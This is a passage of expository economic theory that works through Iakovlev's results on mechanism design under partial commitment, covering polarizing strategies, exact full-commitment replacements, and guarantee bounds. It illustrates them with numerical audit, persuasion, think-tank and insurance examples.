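Iakovlev states the proposition for any full-commitment plan, but it holds only for plans that leave the agent indifferent among the messages. The agent's utilities from the uncommitted principal's responses differ by at most 1, so he is willing to send either of two messages only if their committed utilities differ by at most $(1-\chi)/\chi$, a bound that goes to zero as $\chi$ approaches 1. If a plan gives him 0.1 more utility after one message than after another, he will never send the worse message once $\chi$ is above $1/1.1$, or about 0.91.

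The indifference should also cover messages that no strategy in $\Sigma$ uses. If $\pi$ made such a message more attractive than the others, the agent would switch to it. If $\pi$ made it less attractive, the message might no longer rule out strategies that it ruled out in $Q'$, so $\Sigma$ could grow.

The plan can use only the messages of $Q'$. For example, if $Q'$ has two messages and there are three states, the principal can't plan a separate lottery for each state. The proposition also takes $\Sigma$ as given, so she can't learn from it which sets of strategies a mechanism can support.

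### Why the plan has to change

Suppose the principal keeps the same plan and only raises the commitment probability. Iakovlev's Lemma 5 shows that this does not approximate full commitment. For any fixed plan $\pi$ and any $\chi_n$ approaching 1,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\;\sup_{E\in\mathcal E(\pi,\chi_n)}V\big((\pi,\chi_n),E\big)\;\le\;V_{CT},$$

where $V_{CT}$ is the highest payoff she could get in any equilibrium with no commitment at all.

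If one message gives the agent a strictly higher payoff than the others under $\pi$, he eventually sends only that message, and no non-trivial equilibrium remains. If several messages tie for the highest payoff, he eventually sends only those. Since $\pi$ then doesn't affect his choice among them, the principal's responses when she is not committed must make them equally good for him, as in cheap talk. She would do at least as well by always responding freely to these messages as by following $\pi$, so her payoff is at most what she would get in the corresponding cheap-talk equilibrium, which is at most $V_{CT}$.

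Cheap talk can be informative even if the agent's preferences don't depend on the state. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) found in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* that a sender with such preferences can gain credibility by making favorable information less precise. In the manager's budget problem, the agency can get its maximum payoff of 1 without any commitment. If the manager is honest, the agency gives a medium budget in state A. In state B, it is indifferent between a small and a large budget, so it is willing to toss a coin. The manager then expects the same utility from both reports.

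But Lemma 5 bounds the principal's best payoff, and her guarantee may be much lower. Under a fixed plan that leaves the agent indifferent, babbling is still an equilibrium and gives the principal at most her no-communication payoff, which is 1/2 in the budget problem.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) describes a similar problem in which the side that provides the information makes the commitment. A country's leader wants a firm to invest, and the economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment, worth 2 to the leader, if it believes the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4. It makes a small investment, worth 1, if this probability is between 1/4 and 3/4, and invests nothing if it is lower. The leader designs a report for the central bank to publish. With probability $\chi$ the bank follows the design, and otherwise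 the leader chooses the message after learning the state of the economy.

With $\chi=1$, the best report is "good" with probability 3/4 when the economy is good and 1/4 when it is bad. The firm makes a large investment after "good" and a small one after "bad", so investment averages 3/2. With the same report and any lower $\chi$, the leader would say "good" whenever she could, which would push the firm's belief that the economy is good below 3/4 after a "good" report. The firm would then make only a small investment, as it would with no report.

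The leader can restore the average of 3/2 by designing a more informative report. When $\chi=0.9$, the bank's report can be "good" with probability 0.722 in a good economy and 0.167 in a bad one. The leader's interference raises these probabilities to 3/4 and 1/4. As $\chi$ approaches 1, the adjusted report approaches the original one.

Lipnowski and colleagues prove that, except in special cases, the leader can preserve her best payoff under full credibility after a small loss of credibility by redesigning the report. An exception would arise if the firm made large investments only when it was certain that the economy was good, because it could never be certain once interference was possible. Larger losses of credibility can reduce her payoff much more. At $\chi=2/3$, a fully revealing report still yields an average investment of 4/3, but at any lower $\chi$ the leader can get no more than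 1.

### The best equilibrium under partial commitment

In Lipnowski and colleagues' model, the leader can choose her favorite equilibrium. Iakovlev's Proposition 6 gives a comparable result for a principal who can also choose hers. Even if the principal can't commit fully, some equilibrium of some mechanism gives her a payoff as close as she likes to $\overline V$, the best equilibrium payoff under full commitment.

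Iakovlev derives this from the virtual revelation principle. It is enough to find one mechanism with partial commitment in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. Let $u_\theta$ be the agent's utility from the action the principal would choose if she knew that the state was $\theta$. Take one message for each state, set $\chi'=1/2$, and let the committed plan give the agent utility $1-u_\theta$ after the report $\theta$. If he is honest, each report gives him

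$$\tfrac12(1-u_\theta)+\tfrac12u_\theta=\tfrac12.$$

Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and every message is used. Combining this mechanism with the best full-commitment plan gives an equilibrium in which the principal's payoff is within $2(1-\chi)$ of $\overline V$.

But the mechanism may support other strategies too, and the agent can still use them in any combination. Proposition 6 therefore implies nothing about the guarantee unless honesty is the only supportable strategy. With two states, a mechanism can ensure this.

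### A worked example

In the earlier audit example, the company's payoff from a score $a$ is $1-(a-\theta)^2$, with $\theta=1$ for high standards, and the bank's utility is $\sqrt a$. If high and low standards are now equally likely and there is no communication, the company gives a score of 1/2 and gets 0.75.

The best full-commitment plan gives the bank an expected utility of about 0.648 after either report:

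- After "low", the score is about 0.420 for sure.
- After "high", the score is 2/3 with probability 0.794 and 0 otherwise.

If the bank is honest, the company gets 0.7646, which is $\overline V$. If the bank always lies, the company gets 0.6554, the lowest payoff the plan allows. If the bank tosses a coin to choose its report, the company gets about 0.710.

Suppose the company keeps this plan but commits with probability 0.99. When it isn't committed, its score equals the probability it assigns to high standards. The committed plan treats both reports equally, so the bank will use both only if the uncommitted scores are also equal, which means the reports must be uninformative. Depending on how often the bank says "high", the company gets between 0.677 and 0.744, which is always less than its payoff without communication.

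Now let the company make "low" slightly more attractive under the committed plan. Call the difference in committed utility the gap, and let $\mu_{\text{low}}$ and $\mu_{\text{high}}$ be the company's beliefs that the bank has high standards after each report. The bank uses both reports only if

$$\sqrt{\mu_{\text{high}}}-\sqrt{\mu_{\text{low}}}=\frac{\chi}{1-\chi}\times\text{gap}.$$

If the gap is exactly $(1-\chi)/\chi$, the right-hand side is 1. As in Iakovlev's example with $\chi=1/2$, this forces the bank to reveal its standards completely in any non-trivial equilibrium. (The names of the messages are arbitrary. Calling the better-paid message "low" makes the reports honest, whereas the earlier examples had the labels reversed.)

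The best way for the company to create the gap is to leave the score after "low" unchanged and slightly reduce the chance of a score of 2/3 after "high".

| Commitment probability | Gap | Chance of a score of 2/3 after "high" | Company's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1111 | 0.658 | 0.7337 |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 0.781 | 0.7615 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.792 | 0.7643 |

For any $\chi$ above about 0.61, the guarantee is approximately

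$$0.7646-0.309\,(1-\chi).$$

With $\chi=0.9$, the guarantee is lower than the 0.75 the company could get without asking. Complete information helps the company when it has discretion, but the company has to distort the committed plan to obtain it. The benefit outweighs the loss from this distortion only if $\chi$ is above about 0.953. As $\chi$ approaches 1, the guarantee approaches 0.7646, although full commitment itself guarantees only 0.6554.

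These mechanisms are combinations of the kind used in the proof. $Q'$ uses a plan that gives a score of 0.420 after "low" and 0 after "high", and binds the company with probability 0.607. The gap is then 0.648, which is exactly $(1-\chi')/\chi'$, so honesty is the only supportable strategy. On its own, $Q'$ guarantees a payoff of only 0.643. To reach $\chi=0.99$, the company runs $Q'$ only 2.5% of the time and otherwise carries out the best full-commitment plan. The company's payoff is $0.975\times 0.7646+0.025\times 0.643$, or about 0.7615.

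All these figures leave out pooling. With $\chi=0.99$, for example, every bank could say "low", and the company would get about 0.744.

### How precise the gap has to be

If the gap is even slightly larger than $(1-\chi)/\chi$, the uncommitted scores can't differ by enough to offset it, so the bank always says "low" and there is no non-trivial equilibrium. If the gap is slightly smaller, the uncommitted scores can be closer together, and many pairs of beliefs satisfy the bank's indifference condition. The next table shows what happens as $\chi$ approaches 1 if the gap stays at a fixed percentage of $(1-\chi)/\chi$.

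| Gap, as a share of the exact value | Non-trivial equilibria | How often a low-standards bank lies, at most | Limit of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101% | None | – | – |
| 100% | Honest reporting only | 0% | 0.7646 |
| 95% | A continuum | 11% | 0.755 |
| 90% | A continuum | 23% | 0.744 |

At 95%, the equilibria range from one where low-standards banks say "high" 11% of the time to one where those banks are always honest and high-standards banks say "low" 0.25% of the time. The first is the worst for the company. With this plan, the limit of the guarantee is above 0.75 only if the gap is more than about 93% of its exact value.

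Committing more often doesn't make this easier, because the gap shrinks. With $\chi=0.999$, it is only 0.0010. The company can set the gap only about 0.00007 too low before its guarantee drops below 0.75, and it can't set the gap too high at all.

A small mistake about $\chi$ has similar effects. Suppose the company designs its plan for $\chi=0.99$. If the true commitment probability is 0.991, no non-trivial equilibrium exists. If it is 0.989, low-standards banks may lie up to 21% of the time, and the guarantee is about 0.743.

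The company also needs to know the bank's attitude to risk very precisely, because under the plan the bank has to compare a sure score with a lottery. In the plan for $\chi=0.99$, any error in the difference between the utilities of the score and the lottery counts 99 times as much as the same error in the uncommitted responses. If the bank's utility is $a^{0.49}$ instead of $a^{0.5}$, the difference is 0.0132 instead of 0.0101, and there is no non-trivial equilibrium. If the bank's utility is $a^{0.51}$, the difference is 0.0071, and the company's guarantee falls to about 0.67.

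## When the replacement is exact and when it fails

The first half of Iakovlev's Proposition 5 shows that a full-commitment plan can be approximated by mechanisms with partial commitment, which bind the principal only some of the time. The second half shows that, for a single mechanism with partial commitment, there is a full-commitment plan with exactly the same outcomes for every reporting strategy that the mechanism supports, whereas the standard revelation principle reproduces only one equilibrium.

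An exact replacement exists if the uncommitted principal responds to each message the same way in every non-trivial equilibrium. Iakovlev identifies a class of mechanisms, called polarizing, where this is true. In other mechanisms, her response can change from one equilibrium to another, and then an exact replacement may not exist.

### Polarizing strategies

Suppose the agent uses two messages, "yes" and "no". Each message leads the uncommitted principal to a belief about the state, and she takes an action that is best for her given that belief. As before, $r_m$ is the agent's utility from her response to message $m$. The spread of a reporting strategy is the largest difference between these utilities that her best responses allow:

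$$\Delta(\sigma_A)=\max_{\sigma_P}\,\big|r_{\text{yes}}-r_{\text{no}}\big|.$$

A two-message strategy is polarizing if no other has a larger spread. Let $\overline\Delta$ be the largest spread and $\Sigma^*$ the set of polarizing strategies. The message names are arbitrary, so let "yes" be the message that leads to the response the agent prefers.

With two states, revealing the state completely is always polarizing. The uncommitted principal then takes action 1 in one state and action 0 in the other, which gives a spread of 1, the largest possible. With more states, an agent with two messages has to group some states together. Suppose the state is 0, 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, the agent's utility equals the action, and the principal's payoff is $1-(a-\theta)^2$. Her best response to a message is the expected state given that message.

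| When the agent says "yes" | Response to "yes" | Response to "no" | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in state 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| In states 0.4 and 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| In state 1, and half the time in state 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

The polarizing strategy is to say "yes" only in state 1. By Iakovlev's Proposition 4, there is always a polarizing strategy with a similar form. The agent says "yes" only in a target state and perhaps one other, and he says "no" at least some of the time in every state except the target.

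This is not true in general. If there are four equally likely states, 0, 0.05, 0.95 and 1, saying "yes" in the two high states gives responses of 0.975 and 0.025, a spread of 0.95. Saying "yes" only in state 1 gives a spread of 0.67. The unique polarizing strategy therefore splits the states into two pairs, and there is no single target.

### The gap that leaves only polarizing strategies

A polarizing mechanism is a two-message mechanism with partial commitment that supports a polarizing strategy. Iakovlev's Lemma 4 identifies these mechanisms by a single equality. With $c_m$ again standing for the agent's utility from the committed plan after message $m$, the mechanism is polarizing if and only if

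$$\frac{\chi}{1-\chi}\,\big|c_{\text{yes}}-c_{\text{no}}\big|=\overline\Delta.$$

The equality comes from the condition for the agent to be indifferent between the two messages:

$$\frac{\chi}{1-\chi}\,(c_{\text{no}}-c_{\text{yes}})=r_{\text{yes}}-r_{\text{no}}.$$

If he follows a polarizing strategy and the principal's responses have the full spread, the right-hand side is $\overline\Delta$, and the equality follows. The committed plan has to favor "no" because the uncommitted principal favors "yes".

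Now suppose we know only that the equality holds. In a non-trivial equilibrium of a two-message mechanism, the agent uses both messages, so the uncommitted responses must differ by exactly $\overline\Delta$. Only polarizing strategies make this difference possible, so the mechanism supports no other strategies. It also supports every polarizing strategy, because if the agent follows one and the principal responds with the full spread, the agent is indifferent between the messages and has no reason to deviate. The supportable strategies are therefore exactly the polarizing ones, or $\Sigma(Q)=\Sigma^*$, which is the second part of Lemma 4.

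In the example with states 0, 0.4 and 1, a principal with $\chi=1/2$ can plan action 0 after "yes" and action 0.8 after "no". In the only non-trivial equilibrium, the agent then says "yes" in state 1 and "no" in the other two states. If she planned 0.9 after "no", there would be no non-trivial equilibrium, because the uncommitted responses cannot differ by 0.9. If she planned 0.7, there would be other non-trivial equilibria, including one in which the agent says "yes" in both higher states.

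In earlier examples, the mechanism with reversed labels was polarizing, and so were the audit plans whose gap was exactly $(1-\chi)/\chi$. Each of those examples had two states, so $\overline\Delta$ was 1.

### Averaging the response into the plan

Different polarizing strategies can lead the principal to different beliefs. Iakovlev's Assumption 2 requires them all to give the agent the same pair of utilities, $r^*_{\text{yes}}$ and $r^*_{\text{no}}$, from the uncommitted principal. Under this assumption, we can replace a polarizing mechanism $Q=(\pi,\chi)$ exactly.

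The pair of utilities determines what the uncommitted principal does. She cannot randomize after "yes", because if two actions were equally good for her, only the one the agent prefers would maximize the spread. For the same reason, if two actions tie after "no", she takes the one he likes less. Since the agent's utility is strictly increasing in the action, $r^*_{\text{yes}}$ and $r^*_{\text{no}}$ each correspond to a single action, $a^*_{\text{yes}}$ and $a^*_{\text{no}}$ respectively. She takes these actions in every non-trivial equilibrium of $Q$.

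Now let the principal commit fully to a plan $\hat\pi$. After message $m$, it carries out $\pi_m$ with probability $\chi$ and takes the action $a^*_m$ with probability $1-\chi$. For any polarizing strategy $\sigma_A$, each state and message leads to the same lottery over actions as in the equilibrium $E$ of $Q$ in which the agent follows $\sigma_A$. Therefore

$$V(\hat\pi,\sigma_A)=V(Q,E).$$

The agent's utility from message $m$ is also unchanged, at

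$$\chi\,c_m+(1-\chi)\,r^*_m.$$

This is the same for "yes" and "no", because he was indifferent between them in $Q$, so $\hat\pi$ is incentive-compatible. It is also the same in every equilibrium. Since $Q$ supports all the polarizing strategies and no others, the two sets of payoff pairs are equal:

$$w(Q)=w(\hat\pi,\Sigma^*).$$

This proves the second half of Proposition 5 without using a sequence of mechanisms or a limit. The equality holds at whatever commitment probability $Q$ has.

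The audit company's plan for $\chi=0.99$, with high and low standards equally likely, provides a numerical check. The bank was honest in every non-trivial equilibrium, so a free company gave a score of 0 after "low" and 1 after "high". The replacement plan is as follows:

| Report | Committed plan, used 99% of the time | Full-commitment replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0.420 for sure | 0.420 with probability 0.99, otherwise 0 |
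| "High" | 2/3 with probability 0.781, otherwise 0 | 2/3 with probability 0.774, 1 with probability 0.01, otherwise 0 |

Under the replacement, both reports give the bank an expected utility of 0.642. If the bank is honest, the company gets 0.7615, exactly the guarantee of the original mechanism. But if the company committed to the replacement, a bank that always lied would be just as well off, and the company would get only 0.652. As with the first half of the proposition, the principal still has to run $Q$ to restrict the agent's reports.

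Few full-commitment plans exactly replace a polarizing mechanism, because the lottery after each message has to include the action that the uncommitted principal would take. If it does, the principal can leave part of that action's probability to her own discretion and commit to the rest of the lottery. The company's best plan in this example fails this condition because it gives a score of 0.420 for sure after "low", while a company free to choose would give 0. No polarizing mechanism has exactly the same outcomes as that plan, so the company's guarantee approached 0.7646 without reaching it.

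### What the uniqueness assumption contributes

Iakovlev describes Assumption 2 as generic, meaning that a small change in the payoffs will almost always restore it where it fails. It fails in symmetric cases, such as the three-state example with the middle state moved from 0.4 to 0.5. Saying "yes" only in state 1 then gives responses of 1 and 0.25, and saying "yes" in states 0.5 and 1 gives responses of 0.75 and 0. Both strategies have a spread of 0.75, the largest possible.

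Suppose $\chi=1/2$ and the principal plans action 0 after "yes" and action 0.75 after "no". This mechanism is polarizing, and it has two non-trivial equilibria, one for each strategy. If the agent says "yes" only in state 1, he gets

$$\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot 1=\tfrac12\cdot 0.75+\tfrac12\cdot 0.25=0.5.$$

If he says "yes" in the two higher states, he gets $\tfrac12\cdot 0.75=0.375$ from either message. A full-commitment plan that makes him willing to use both messages gives him the same utility whichever strategy he follows, so no such plan can reproduce both equilibria. The principal could average either pair of responses into the plan, but the plan would then match only one equilibrium.

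The assumption also makes the set of polarizing strategies convex. If the same two actions are best responses to each of two strategies, they are best responses to any mixture of the two, so the mixture is also polarizing. In the symmetric example, an agent who mixes evenly between the two strategies says "yes" half the time in the middle state, and the spread is only 2/3. Convexity helps the principal find her worst case because her payoff under a fixed plan is linear in the agent's strategy, so it is lowest at a corner of the set.

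Assumption 2 allows more than one strategy to be polarizing. It also allows the principal's beliefs to vary across equilibria, as long as her actions do not.

### When the response moves with the agent's strategy

An exact replacement can fail outside the class of polarizing mechanisms, even with two states and no ties. Under partial commitment, the agent's strategy affects the principal's payoff by determining how often each message arrives in each state and by changing what the uncommitted principal infers from a message, and therefore what she does. A full-commitment plan fixes her actions, so only the first effect remains.

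Let the state be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and suppose again that the agent's utility equals the action and the principal's payoff is $1-(a-\theta)^2$. Let $\chi=1/2$, and let the committed plan take action 0 after "yes" and action 1/2 after "no". When the principal is free, her action equals her belief that the state is 1. Write $x$ for her belief after "no" and $y$ for her belief after "yes". The agent is indifferent if

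$$\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\,y=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad y=x+\tfrac12.$$

The only other restriction Bayes's law puts on these beliefs is that they average to the prior, a point Kamenica and Gentzkow emphasize in *Bayesian Persuasion*. If the agent says "yes" with probability $P$, the average belief is $x+P/2$. Setting this equal to the prior of 1/2 gives $P=1-2x$. Both messages have positive probability exactly when $x$ is strictly between 0 and 1/2, and every such $x$ gives a non-trivial equilibrium.

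The agent's payoff from either message is $\tfrac14+\tfrac x2$. For the principal, we can calculate the two cases separately. When the plan binds her, she gets $\tfrac12-x$ on average after "yes" and $\tfrac34$ after "no". When she is free, her expected loss is the variance of the state given her belief, so she gets $\tfrac34+x^2$ after "yes" and $1-x+x^2$ after "no". Weighting the messages by their probabilities gives

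$$\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac12-\tfrac x2+2x^2\Big)+\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac34+\tfrac x2-x^2\Big)=\tfrac58+\tfrac{x^2}{2}.$$

| Belief after "no" | Belief after "yes" | Says "yes" in state 1 | Says "yes" in state 0 | Agent's payoff | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 96% | 64% | 0.300 | 0.630 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% | 25% | 0.375 | 0.656 |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 36% | 4% | 0.450 | 0.705 |

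The agent's payoff takes every value between 1/4 and 1/2. No full-commitment plan can have this set of outcomes, because a plan that makes the agent willing to send both messages pays him the same amount in all of them. (As in the example with reversed labels, the principal would do better to ask nothing, which would give her 3/4.)

Suppose we try to replace the mechanism anyway by averaging in the responses from the equilibrium with $x=1/4$. The resulting plan chooses between actions 0 and 3/4 with equal probability after "yes", and between 1/2 and 1/4 after "no". It reproduces that one equilibrium exactly. If the agent instead follows the strategy from another equilibrium, the principal is now acting on outdated beliefs. Both of her beliefs should have moved by $x-\tfrac14$, and with squared losses the error costs her

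$$\tfrac12\Big(x-\tfrac14\Big)^2,$$

where the factor of one half is the probability that she would have been free to adapt.

This loss cannot be negative in any two-message mechanism. When the principal is free to choose her response, she plays her best response to the agent's actual strategy, so an old response cannot do better. The worst payoff from the averaged plan is therefore a lower bound on the original mechanism's guarantee. In this example, the bound is 0.594 and the true guarantee is 0.625. Iakovlev observes more generally that calculating a mechanism's worst-case payoff from a fixed plan can understate it.

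The payoff pairs cannot all match, but the principal's payoffs alone sometimes can. Consider a plan that always takes action 1/2 after "no", and after "yes" takes 0, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Under the strategy indexed by $x$, it gives her $\tfrac58+\tfrac x4$. As $x$ varies, this covers the same interval as her payoffs in the original mechanism, from 5/8 to 3/4, so the worst case is the same. But the agent always gets 1/2, and at $x=1/4$ the principal gets 0.688 instead of 0.656. The principal could therefore use this plan to calculate her guarantee, but not to work out what happens in each equilibrium.

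She could also eliminate the multiplicity by changing the committed plan. If she takes action 1 after "no" instead of 1/2, she has the polarizing mechanism with reversed labels, which supports only full revelation. In general, when equilibria differ in what the uncommitted principal does, she can use the committed plan to rule some of them out. If they differ only in what she believes, the agent's incentives are identical in all of them, so no committed plan can rule out one without ruling out the others.

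### An exact replacement with a poor guarantee

The version of Iakovlev's audit example with linear payoffs has this second kind of multiplicity. Payoffs are $a$ for high standards and $1-a$ for low, and high standards have probability 0.4. The company's best full-commitment plan gives it 2/3 if the bank is honest, compared with 0.6 if it asks the bank nothing.

With these payoffs, a free company gives a score of 1 whenever it thinks high standards are more likely than not, and 0 whenever it thinks they are less likely. Honest reporting therefore gives a spread of 1, but so does any strategy in which the report "high" raises the company's belief to at least 1/2. Let $s_h$ and $s_l$ be the probabilities that banks with high and low standards say "high". The strategy is polarizing if

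$$0.4\,s_h\ge 0.6\,s_l,\qquad\text{or}\qquad s_l\le\tfrac23\,s_h,$$

and both reports have positive probability. All these strategies draw the same responses at full spread, a score of 1 after "high" and 0 after "low". Assumption 2 holds, and a mechanism whose gap satisfies the equality in Lemma 4 has an exact full-commitment replacement.

That does not give the company a good guarantee. By the first half of Proposition 5, the company can get arbitrarily close to the outcomes of its best plan while limiting the bank to polarizing strategies, but some of those strategies are bad for the company.

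| How banks report | High-standards banks say "high" | Low-standards banks say "high" | Company's payoff under its best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 100% | 0% | 0.667 |
| Half of low-standards banks lie | 100% | 50% | 0.600 |
| As many low-standards banks lie as possible | 100% | 67% | 0.578 |
| Almost everyone says "low" | 1% | 0% | 0.579 |

The worst case is 0.578, below the 0.6 that the company gets without asking.

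Changing the plan cannot raise the guarantee above 0.6. In every polarizing mechanism, the bank can say "high" so rarely that the report hardly affects the company's average payoff. The company then gets almost exactly what it would get if every bank said "low", which is at most its no-communication payoff of 0.6.

Other mechanisms have the same problem. Suppose the gap is smaller than the equality requires. If a rare report of "high" leads the company to believe that both standards are equally likely, every score is equally good for it, so it may choose a score that makes the bank indifferent. This again gives a non-trivial equilibrium in which almost every bank says "low". With more than two messages, the same construction works for the two messages that the committed plan rewards most. If the gap between those two is too large for any response to offset, no non-trivial equilibrium exists,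 and Iakovlev assigns the mechanism a payoff of 0.6. The best guarantee of any mechanism is therefore 0.6, even though the best equilibrium gives the company 0.667.

The rare report also shows that Lemma 4 is ambiguous. When the company believes both standards are equally likely, it could respond with a score of 1, so the strategy counts as polarizing. But in the equilibrium just described, its actual response produces a smaller spread, so the mechanism supports a polarizing strategy without satisfying the equality in the lemma. The definition of a polarizing mechanism should therefore require the full spread to occur in equilibrium.

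The example violates another of Iakovlev's conditions, Assumption 1, which allows the principal at most two best actions at any belief. But satisfying Assumption 1 would not solve the problem. Suppose the company's payoffs are $a^2$ for high standards and $(1-a)^2$ for low standards. When the company thinks both are equally likely, only the scores 0 and 1 are best, and Assumption 1 holds. The company can still randomize between them to make the bank indifferent, so almost every bank may again say "low". The best equilibrium now gives the company about 0.634, but its guarantee is still 0.6.

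The problem is that the company's response stays the same over a wide range of beliefs. With the payoff $1-(a-\theta)^2$ and the same prior of 0.4, every change in belief changes the score, and only complete honesty has a spread of 1. The company gets 0.76 without communication and about 0.785 in the best equilibrium. Since complete honesty is the only polarizing strategy, the company can guarantee itself a payoff arbitrarily close to 0.785.

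## Using the principle to find the best guarantee

To find the mechanism with the highest guarantee, a principal would have to find every non-trivial equilibrium of every committed plan at every commitment probability. Iakovlev's Proposition 2 replaces this search with a full-commitment problem:

$$V^*=\sup_{\pi}\;\inf_{\sigma\in\Sigma^*}V(\pi,\sigma).$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over the incentive-compatible plans with two messages, "yes" and "no", which are the plans that give the agent the same expected utility after either message. The principal chooses a plan, and an adversary then chooses the polarizing strategy that is worst for the principal under that plan. The adversary's options don't depend on the plan, so the principal only has to work out $\Sigma^*$ once.

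By the virtual revelation principle, she can get arbitrarily close to $V^*$ by running a polarizing mechanism with small probability and otherwise carrying out the best plan. No polarizing mechanism can do better, because each one has the same outcomes as some incentive-compatible plan used with $\Sigma^*$. It remains to show that no other kind of mechanism has a higher guarantee.

### Why two messages are enough

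Iakovlev proves (Theorem 1) that polarizing mechanisms are sufficient if Assumptions 2 and 3 hold. Assumption 2 is that all polarizing strategies draw the same pair of responses from the uncommitted principal, and Assumption 3 concerns cheap talk. Extra messages have two opposite effects, so the result is not obvious. They give the agent more ways to report, which can add bad equilibria. But a message that nobody sends can eliminate an equilibrium if the agent would rather switch to that message, as in Palfrey and Srivastava's example.

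The proof compares an arbitrary mechanism $Q$ with a polarizing strategy $\sigma$. The agent will use both of the messages that $Q$'s committed plan rewards most only if the uncommitted responses to them differ by $\chi/(1-\chi)$ times the gap between their committed utilities. Suppose this required difference is no larger than $\overline\Delta$, the largest spread that any two-message strategy can produce.

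If the agent follows $\sigma$, the principal's responses can differ by $\overline\Delta$. Adding noise to his reports, so that "yes" sometimes becomes "no" and vice versa, moves her beliefs after both messages toward the prior. As the noise increases, the spread between her responses can shrink continuously to zero. (If her best action jumps, she can randomize between the two actions.) At some noise level, the spread equals the scaled gap and the agent is indifferent. He has no reason to send any other message, because the plan rewards it less and an uncommitted principal would respond to it with the worst action for him.

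$Q$ therefore has an equilibrium in which the agent's reports are a noisier version of $\sigma$. A principal who received the reports from $\sigma$ could add the noise herself and then do whatever she would have done in that equilibrium. This is a two-message, full-commitment plan, and it is incentive-compatible because the agent was indifferent in $Q$. It follows that

$$\text{guarantee of }Q\;\le\;\max_\pi V(\pi,\sigma)\qquad\text{for every }\sigma\in\Sigma^*.$$

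If there is only one polarizing strategy, this completes the argument. If there are several, the plan that matches $Q$ depends on which $\sigma$ we started from, and the adversary could respond with a different one. Iakovlev uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that some polarizing strategy is the worst one for the plan built from it.

The minimax theorem leads to the same conclusion more directly. The principal's payoff is linear in the plan and also in the agent's strategy, and $\Sigma^*$ is convex under Assumption 2. The order of the two choices therefore doesn't matter:

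$$\max_\pi\inf_{\sigma\in\Sigma^*}V(\pi,\sigma)=\inf_{\sigma\in\Sigma^*}\max_\pi V(\pi,\sigma).$$

The right side is at least the guarantee of $Q$, by the previous inequality, and the left side is what polarizing mechanisms can approach.

### When cheap talk already helps the agent

If the scaled gap is larger than $\overline\Delta$, the agent's reward for the plan's best message is so large that no uncommitted response could make another message equally attractive. Any non-trivial equilibrium must leave the best message unused. To keep the agent from switching to it, the uncommitted principal must give him more than $\overline\Delta$ after every message he does use.

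Iakovlev shows that $\overline\Delta$ is at least the utility the agent would get from an uncommitted principal who had learned nothing. In a non-trivial equilibrium, the agent's reports would therefore have to make an uncommitted principal treat him better, after every message, than she would without any information. Lipnowski and Ravid proved that if some way of revealing information gives the agent at least a certain payoff after every message, and that payoff exceeds what he would get by revealing nothing, then he can also get it in a cheap-talk equilibrium. Under Assumption 3, no cheap-talk equilibrium gives the agent more than he would get without communication, so the mechanism has no non-trivial equilibrium. Iakovlev assigns such a mechanism the no-communication payoff, which the principal can also get from a plan that ignores the agent.

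One of Lipnowski and Ravid's examples violates this assumption. A think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, exactly one of which is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gets 0 from the status quo, 1 from reform 1 and 2 from reform 2, whichever reform is good. The lawmaker adopts a reform only if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4, and at exactly 3/4 he is indifferent between it and the status quo. Without advice, he keeps the status quo.

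Suppose the think tank recommends reform 2 whenever it is good and one third of the time when it isn't, and otherwise recommends reform 1. A recommendation of reform 1 is always correct, so the lawmaker follows it. A recommendation of reform 2 is correct with probability 3/4, so he is willing to toss a coin between reform 2 and the status quo. Both recommendations are worth 1 to the think tank, compared with 0 if it stays silent.

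Iakovlev suggests that an agent who could gain in this way would already have revealed his information before the principal designed a mechanism. But the assumption is stronger than necessary, because the proof only requires that cheap talk give the agent at most $\overline\Delta$. In the think tank's case, one message can lead to reform 2 and another to the status quo, which is a spread of 2, while cheap talk gives the think tank only 1.

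If cheap talk could give the agent more than $\overline\Delta$, a third message might be useful even if the agent never sent it. The principal could reward that message so highly that the agent would switch to it unless his other two messages led an uncommitted principal to treat him very well. Uninformative reports would not lead to such treatment, so they could not form an equilibrium. Iakovlev conjectures that a modified version of Theorem 1 covers such problems.

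### The formula for one polarizing strategy

If there is only one polarizing strategy, $\sigma^*$, the adversary has no choice to make. Iakovlev calls this condition Assumption 4. Let $P^*(m)$ be the probability of message $m$ under $\sigma^*$, and let $\mu^*(\theta\mid m)$ be the probability of state $\theta$ after that message. Averaging the principal's payoff functions over the states behind each message gives

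$$\gamma_m(u)=\sum_\theta\mu^*(\theta\mid m)\,\gamma_\theta(u),$$

where $\gamma_\theta(u)$ is again her payoff in state $\theta$ from the action that gives the agent utility $u$. Theorem 2 says that under Assumptions 3 and 4,

$$V^*=\max_{u\in[0,1]}\Big[P^*(\text{yes})\,\gamma^{co}_{\text{yes}}(u)+P^*(\text{no})\,\gamma^{co}_{\text{no}}(u)\Big].$$

This is the formula for her best equilibrium payoff $\overline V$ with the two messages in place of the states, so she can choose only one lottery per message instead of one per state.

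Iakovlev names the states by what the agent says in them under the strategy in Proposition 4. The agent always says "yes" in the target state, sometimes in the link state, and never in the pooled states. If there is no link state, the principal's question amounts to "Is the state the target?", which the agent answers honestly. Theorem 2 doesn't depend on this form, so it also covers cases like the earlier one with two pairs of states.

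### Two insurance examples

Iakovlev illustrates the formula with a company that sets the premium for a health insurance applicant, who is equally likely to be a high, medium or low risk. The applicant always wants a lower premium. The company's preferred premiums would give the three types utilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. Its payoff falls away on either side of these values, approximately as

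$$\gamma_\theta(u)=\exp\!\left(\frac{b_\theta^2}{(u-u_\theta)^2-b_\theta^2}\right)\quad\text{if }|u-u_\theta|<b_\theta,\text{ and 0 otherwise},$$

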